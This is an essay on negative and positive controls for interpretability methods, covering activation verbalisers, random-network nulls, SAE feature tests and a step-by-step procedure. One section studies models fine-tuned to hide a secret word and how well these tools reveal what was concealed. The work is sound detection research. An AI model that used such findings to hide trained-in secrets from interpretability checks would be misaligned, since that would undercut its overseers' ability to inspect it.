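In the first version, the facts matched what the names suggested, so a model could guess that someone with a Portuguese name came from Brazil. The trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and the trained verbaliser's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers fit the original facts better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned. In the third version, the researchers made up both the people and the attributes, and neither verbaliser got any answers right.

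The activations may not have contained the facts in readable form, which could also explain these failures. With a larger set of made-up people, a linear probe trained on the target model's activations averaged only 25% over the six attributes. But a further test suggests that the verbalisers relied on their own knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the verbaliser on the made-up facts and left the target model untrained, so any correct answer had to come from the verbaliser.

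| Models that had learned the facts | Patchscopes | Latent interpretation tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the verbaliser | 0.37 | 0.27 |

These are averages over the six attributes. Both verbalisers did at least as well when the target model had never learned the facts as when it had. A researcher who tested only a target model that had learned the facts could not have noticed that its knowledge made no difference.

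Activation oracles do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the test, using shuffled facts that the oracles had not learned. In three open models, average accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all the training data. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore seem to recover some facts stored only in the target model, although the open models answered more than 80% of questions correctly when asked directly.

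The untrained oracle is a weak control, because it may fail only because it hasn't been trained to use the placeholders. A better control would give the trained oracle activations from the target model before fine-tuning, with the same names in the prompt. Its accuracy would show how often it can guess the right food or country from a short list of common answers.

### Words that appear for every model

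Blasi Núñez and colleagues found good evidence that natural language autoencoders use the activation. They combined activations to form analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", adding the activation for "Baghdad" to the one for "Greece" and subtracting the one for "Athens". In four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions mentioned the fourth word of the analogy ("Iraq" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

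"Baghdad" alone might have suggested Iraq, so the researchers also generated descriptions of the third word's activation by itself. They kept only the analogies in which those descriptions never mentioned the answer. The combined vector still produced the answer 77% to 82% of the time.

They next tested whether the autoencoders could reveal what fine-tuning had changed. For each of four original models, they used 20 Taboo models, each hiding a different word. They ran both the original and Taboo models on neutral prompts that never mentioned the secret word, subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's, and had the autoencoder describe the difference. The secret word often appeared in the descriptions, most reliably for positions before the user's prompt. Other researchers similarly found traces of baking on unrelated web text.

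To check for false positives, the researchers counted how often the descriptions for each Taboo model mentioned the other models' secret words. Most words appeared much more often for the model that was hiding them. But "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared frequently for all the models, so the high success rates for these two words were mostly an artifact. The autoencoders tend to begin their descriptions with a genre or format, such as a blog article, which may be why they mention books and songs so often.

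The false-positive rate matters even more when researchers sample several descriptions and count a success if any of them contains the word, as this study did with four. If a word appears in 10% of descriptions regardless of the model, and the samples are independent, it will appear in at least one of four descriptions 34% of the time:

*1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34*

Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the autoencoders further, with a bonus for naming the secret words of six Taboo models. The same control helped test whether this training had only taught the autoencoders to mention more objects. On seven other Taboo models, the Qwen autoencoder's descriptions named the right secret word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, while mentions of the wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. So the autoencoder had become better at describing the differences. The Gemma autoencoder improved less, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

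This control can't test every claim in the study. The researchers also looked for words such as "hint" and "secret" as signs that a model was concealing something. All 20 Taboo models conceal something, so comparing them with one another doesn't show how often such words appear by default. Measuring that would require models fine-tuned for something unrelated, such as the study's models that learned to give bad medical advice.

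### Zero, random and mismatched activations

Researchers can replace the activation that a verbaliser receives in several ways, and each tests a different source for the description.

| What the verbaliser receives | What a plausible answer would show |
|---|---|
| The question alone | The question suggests the answer |
| The question and the original text | The answer doesn't require activations |
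| A random vector | The verbaliser writes plausible text from meaningless input |
| An activation from an unrelated text | The answer is one that the verbaliser gives for many texts |
| An activation from a model that never learned the fact | The fact came from the verbaliser or the prompt |

A vector of zeros can't serve as a null for the oracles because their scaling formula divides by the vector's length. The researcher can leave the placeholders unchanged instead. Scaling also complicates comparisons between models. If fine-tuning hardly changed an activation, the difference between the two models may be mostly noise, and scaling makes the noise given to the verbaliser as strong as a real difference. Natural language autoencoders also use vectors of a fixed length, so they have the same problem.

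Researchers should therefore check the size of a difference before asking a verbaliser to describe it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations to predict how well an autoencoder would work on a fine-tuned model. On neutral prompts, the median squared distance was 9% to 18% of the typical variation between prompts, depending on the model. A second fine-tuning run on neutral data could show how much of such a difference is specific to the secret.

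Random vectors are also off-distribution for a verbaliser trained on real activations. A verbaliser that produces nonsense from random vectors may still invent details from real ones. Activations from unrelated texts are a stricter test because they are ordinary inputs. If an oracle reports that a passage is about taxes, the researcher can ask it the same question about activations from a hundred passages on other subjects. If it answers "taxes" for thirty of them, its original answer is weak evidence that the first passage is about taxes.

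Such comparisons are especially important because verbalisers give little sign when they are guessing. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles are often wrong and, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, answer even when their confidence is low. Asking several times doesn't solve this, since an oracle can repeat the same guess. The word "book" also appeared repeatedly, and only the comparison with other models showed that it meant nothing.

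## What passing or failing a control establishes

A finding fails a negative control if it still appears after the researcher removes its supposed cause, and passes if it disappears. The case against a finding that fails has three premises:

1. The control removes the claimed cause.
2. The control changes nothing else that affects the result.
3. The method could have detected a difference.

If all three are true, a finding that persists does not depend on the claimed cause. In the sentiment example, the probe still scored 65% after the researcher deleted the reviews, so its ability to beat guessing doesn't depend on them.

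A failed control takes away evidence for a claim about the network but doesn't show that the claim is false. The layer may still represent the sentiment of reviews well, even if a badly designed probe learned only film titles.

### Whether the control removes the cause

A finding can persist on an input meant to be uninformative because the network supplies the information that the researcher removed. For example, a language model may associate a famous film with good reviews, and a vision transformer may store information about the whole picture at a patch of blank background.

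Researchers also have to decide which cause they are testing. Hunter and colleagues use the example of whether coffee raises blood pressure. Comparing coffee with no drink measures the effect of everything in the cup, including the liquid. Comparing it with water leaves out the effect of the liquid, and comparing it with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of the caffeine. Deleting a film review is more like replacing coffee with nothing, because the sentiment disappears along with the review's length, subject and style. Replacing the review with a neutral one of the same film and the same length would be closer to replacing coffee with decaf.

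Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, point out that a clean control is hard to build when the thing the researcher wants to remove also affects the surface features used to judge the result. For example, a review's wording depends on its sentiment, so researchers can't remove the sentiment without changing some of the words. In such cases, Kamitani and Shirakawa fall back on several imperfect controls and check whether they agree.

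### Whether it changes anything else

A blank used as a control can itself cause the output being tested. Black squares made ResNet-50 more likely to answer "crossword puzzle". If a researcher covered a real crossword with black squares and the network gave the same answer, the squares might have caused it, so the control would not show that the network had ignored the puzzle in the uncovered image.

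Clinical trials have a similar problem, because taking a pill can affect patients even if it contains no drug. Hunter and colleagues explain that measuring this effect requires an extra group of patients who know they are taking a placebo. For a vision-language model, the equivalent is to compare a grey image with no image. Qwen3.5-397B was 29 points less accurate at estimating sizes with the grey image than with no image, although neither condition showed it the object.

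A control can also pass because two unwanted effects cancel out. For example, padding preserves a review's length, which a probe could use, but it may disrupt the model so badly that the probe scores only 50%. *Negative controls*, an epidemiology paper, warns that opposing biases can hide each other this way, and that a failed control may reflect a different bias from the one researchers suspected.

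Epidemiologists can't verify that a control shares the biases of the main result, and they often don't explain why they expect it to. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% gave a reason for assuming shared biases, and 43.5% didn't specify which type of bias the control was meant to detect. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can run the same network on as many uninformative inputs as they like and measure how each one changes its activations, but they still have to decide which changes matter.

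### Whether the method could have detected a difference

A finding can seem to persist because the test is too small. If the researcher tried the sentiment probe on only 20 complete prompts and 20 emptied ones, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a real fall from 80% to 65% could easily go unnoticed.

The comparison can also be too coarse to show that a method depends on the weights. The gradient of a weighted sum, *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, consists of the weights, so Adebayo and colleagues could be sure that randomizing the weights would change a gradient map. But when researchers ignored the signs of the scores, maps from integrated gradients looked much the same for trained and random networks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues more generally that an attribution method can fail the weight-randomization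 test even if it is sensitive to the weights.

Low sensitivity can also make a finding pass too easily. Bots and colleagues warn that a negative control may show no effect only because the estimate is imprecise. They add that negative controls are sometimes poor at catching errors that shrink an effect, and that positive controls may catch these better. For instance, if someone randomly mislabelled a third of the film reviews, the sentiment probe would do worse on complete prompts, and its results on the emptied prompts wouldn't explain the drop.

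### When the finding disappears

If a finding disappears on a blank input that didn't disrupt the network, the finding depended on something the control removed, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. For example, the steering vectors for "expected" behaviour easily outperformed random vectors, but mostly because they favoured the letter C.

A finding that passes one control can therefore fail another. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports tests of 141 hypotheses about the geometry of activations in models trained on biological data. About 40 gave results in the expected direction. Roughly 27 of these passed their main null control, but fewer than 15 passed a stricter audit.

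### Comparing a result with many random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a result a "dead salmon" when a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example is the random BERT network described earlier. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and computed each layer's principal components, the directions along which these averages varied most. They then tested each component for a correlation with sentiment at p < 0.05, deliberately without correcting for multiple tests.

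That correction wouldn't explain why probes on the same network also did better than chance. For that, the paper proposes a test against many random networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* random ones, scores each result, and calculates:

*p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) ÷ (B + 1)*

The 1 counts the real score. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1 scores. With 20 random networks, it would rank first by chance 1 time in 21, so 20 null runs can reach a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, as with the shuffled word categories. If one random network matches the trained network's score, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

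Using more random networks makes lower p-values possible. With 100, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099. That is still too high for a researcher who tests 12 layers and uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The threshold would be 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.0042, and reaching it takes at least 239 random networks.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

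| What the probe predicted | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All layers did better | No layer did significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Layers did better | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Layers did far better | The final layers did significantly better |

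The random networks used for the place data kept the trained word embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and a probe on the last random layer explained about 38%. Most of the location information a probe could read from Pythia's layers was therefore already in its embeddings, though its later layers added some.

The sentiment result shows that beating random guessing, which every layer did by a wide margin, was poor evidence that the layers had learned anything. It doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and the test may have been too weak to confirm it. The probes were trained on only 900 sentences at a time, and BERT's activations have 768 entries, so the probes could easily have overfitted.

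The paper also says that no dead salmons can remain when the null is a network with fully random weights. This is too strong, because at a 5% threshold up to one in twenty networks that had learned nothing relevant would still pass.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

The main argument of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is about a problem that no null can solve. The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to go wrong:

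- The estimate contains random error.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researcher measured something other than what the claim is about.

Standard statistics can account for random error, and null networks can often show that a researcher measured the wrong thing, but neither helps researchers choose between explanations that all fit the data.

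The paper's example is a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit responsible by setting everything outside a candidate circuit to zero. The table shows what each candidate predicts, including in two experiments where the input is 0 but the researcher sets one component to 1.

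| Circuit | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits score perfectly. Comparing them with random networks wouldn't help, because none can score higher than a perfect circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct answer, the pair, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Only the forced values show that the network uses both.

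In this example, the researcher knows which components to force, but in a large network, where backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, finding the right experiment is an unsolved problem. The paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits instead of picking one. It also proves that, when at least one explanation fits perfectly, asking fewer questions about a network never reduces the number that do.

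The paper answers five views that differ from its own:

| View | Reply |
|---|---|
| Interpretability needs better methods, not statistics | Many of the improvements so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical |
| Each network implements one true algorithm, which researchers should look for | They still need evidence that singles it out |
| Researchers can choose the simplest explanation | Several may be equally simple |
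| Explanations can just describe a network's behaviour, without causal claims | Many claims are about what a component does, which is causal |
| Explanations only need to be useful | A test of usefulness can also give good scores to empty explanations |

The reply about usefulness is convincing, since SAEs with frozen random parts came close to trained ones on some practical benchmarks. The reply about simplicity is weaker because the tie between A and B depends on their being exact copies, and components in trained networks usually differ in some way that could break the tie. But the paper also cites a study of small networks in which many incompatible circuits remained after the researchers selected for both accuracy and size.

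The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This seems right, as long as researchers don't later present an exploratory result as a tested one.

### Rejecting every null is not enough

Controls can also test the rule that researchers use to accept a finding. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) evaluates such rules with three rates:

- Null acceptance is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the rule accepts.
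- Positive acceptance is the share of genuine candidates that it accepts.
- Consequence agreement is the share of accepted candidates that an independent test supports.

The clearest case of high null acceptance comes from physics. Researchers often try to describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and they may accept a description if its variables predict their own future values. A description that turns every state into zero easily meets this criterion, because zero is always followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of numerical errors. A second criterion, which required the description to preserve measurements of the original system, rejected it on all 129.

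On 24 artificial systems with known answers, self-prediction alone accepted 47 of 72 empty descriptions. With the second rule added, the test rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 correct descriptions.

A similar case arises in interpretability when researchers fit a map between the activations of two language models to claim that the activations correspond. CKA, a common similarity score, compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so it can't detect a change in the map, however much data is used. When researchers rotated a map at random, the variance it explained fell from 0.82 to −0.96, where 1 is perfect, but CKA stayed at 0.61. An intervention did expose the false maps. The researchers changed an activation in one model, used the map to make the matching change in the other, and checked whether the two models' outputs shifted in the same way.

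The experiment with SAE features had the opposite problem, because the rule rejected every null but accepted many features that a further test didn't support. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next token that became most overrepresented when the feature fired:

*enrichment = how often the token comes next when the feature fires ÷ how often it comes next overall*

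The rule accepted any feature with an enrichment above 4. In each of the four settings, the researchers tested the rule on a random direction, a feature with its entries scrambled, a feature with noise added, and a feature that almost never fired. None of these 16 controls had an enrichment above 1.2.

The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features in each setting and removed each feature's contribution from the activations. They counted a feature as supported if removing it made the model worse at predicting the feature's token, and significantly more so than at predicting other tokens. They matched each feature with control features that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different token. They could test 405 features, and excluded the rest mostly because the token was too rare in the test text.

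Ablation supported 45% of the features that passed the enrichment rule, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. Passing the rule is therefore evidence about what a feature does, but more than half of the features that passed it failed the ablation test.

The gap between 45% and 0.5% is slightly exaggerated because each feature was tested once, while its three controls counted as a pass only if at least two of them passed. With a single control per feature, the controls' pass rate was 2%. The 45% also excludes features too rare to test, and counting those as unsupported would reduce it to 31%.

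An unsupported feature isn't necessarily a misinterpreted one, because the ablation test may have missed its effect. To check this, the researchers ran a positive control. They estimated the direction that most affects the score of each feature's token and ablated that direction, which should have harmed predictions of the token in particular. The results, in percent, were:

| Setting | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
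|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24 | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42 | 2 | 7 | 93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58 | 0 | 55 | 19 |

The positive control worked in the smaller model and failed in both settings of the larger one. At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, ablating the direction usually harmed other predictions more than predictions of the token. The ablation test can't have been completely insensitive there, since it supported 42% of the features. The directions were probably poor positive controls, so the test's sensitivity in that model is unknown.

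In Pythia-160M, ablation detected 90% of the positive controls but supported only 40% of the features. If the features' effects were as easy to detect as the controls' effects, the true share would be about 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 44%, so low sensitivity would explain little of the shortfall. But the researchers designed the positive controls to affect the token, which may have made the controls easier to detect than typical features.

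The result also depended on which consequence the researchers tested. When they activated features on text where those features were normally silent, and checked whether this helped the model predict the token, the share supported rose to 65%. The share supported by at least one of the two tests was 70%. The researchers hadn't planned the activation test in advance and didn't run it on matched controls, so nobody knows how many unrelated features would also have passed. Both tests also define a feature's meaning as a single token, so a feature that helps to predict many related words could fail for any one of them.

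### What 0 out of 16 shows

A null acceptance rate of 0 out of 16 sounds better than it is. If the rule really accepts a share *q* of empty features, and the nulls are independent draws, the probability that it rejects all 16 is *(1 − q)¹⁶*. This stays above 5% until *q* reaches:

*q = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17*

The result is therefore compatible with a rule that accepts up to about 17% of empty features.

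Kamitani and Shirakawa explain why this rate matters so much. They measure the evidence in a convincing result by a likelihood ratio:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false*

A negative control estimates how often empty features pass a test. If the enrichment rule passes nearly all genuine features and 17% of empty ones, passing multiplies the odds that a feature is genuine by about 6. If one feature in ten is genuine, only about 40% of the features that pass will be genuine. If the rule passed just 1% of empty features, that share would rise to about 92%, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1% requires testing 299 empty features and having none pass.

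The 16 nulls weren't independent draws either, because the researchers chose four kinds and repeated each in four settings. If the repetitions added nothing, the effective sample size would be 4 and the limit would be 53%. The nulls were also easy to reject. Adding noise to a feature with an enrichment of more than 100 reduced the enrichment to about 1, so none came close to the threshold of 4. The paper acknowledges that this set "tests little". In an earlier version of the experiment, which defined the tokens differently, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed.

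It recommends reporting results separately for each type of null and stating what each null preserves and destroys. A random direction preserves almost nothing about a feature. A feature from an SAE trained on a random network would be much harder to reject, because it can fire on real words.

### A procedure

The following procedure addresses these problems in order, using the sentiment probe as an example.

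1. State the claim precisely enough for a result to count against it. "The model understands sentiment" is too vague. "This layer carries information about the review's sentiment beyond what the title and website reveal" says what to remove and what to keep.

2. Choose several blanks with different weaknesses, such as deleted reviews, cookery passages and reviews swapped between films. Bots and colleagues mention a suggestion to rank controls by reliability in advance, so that researchers know which to trust if they disagree. They also warn that averaging the controls can make opposite biases look like no bias.

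3. Fix the threshold before seeing any results. The researcher might decide that the probe must score at least five points higher on complete prompts than on every kind of blank. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows how hard it is to stick to a plan. The researchers wrote down their analysis before the first run with matched controls, which gave 46% for the features and 7% for the controls. They then changed how they chose each feature's token, how they ablated the feature and how many controls it had, among other things. Most of the changes look like improvements, and the researchers disclosed them all, but they made them knowing the first result.

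4. Run the whole pipeline on the blanks, including any search for the best result. In an example from Kamitani and Shirakawa, a single analysis produces a convincing result 90% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 45. If the researcher tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of a convincing false result is *1 − 0.98²⁰*, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 2.7. A researcher who picked the best of 20 layers for the sentiment probe should therefore train probes on all 20 layers for each blank and pick the best again. Testing the blanks only at the winning layer would make the control too easy to pass.

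5. Add a positive control of realistic strength. The researcher could insert a single mildly critical sentence into otherwise neutral reviews and check that the probe detects it. A probe that detects only blunt reviews such as "I hated every minute" might still miss the sentiment in ordinary ones.

6. Test a consequence that the probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee. If the model uses the direction that the probe found, reversing the activations along it should change the model's verdict on the review. It should have little effect on unrelated answers, such as the name of the website, and changes of the same size in random directions should rarely change the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the layer may still contain the sentiment, but the researcher has no evidence that the model uses it there.
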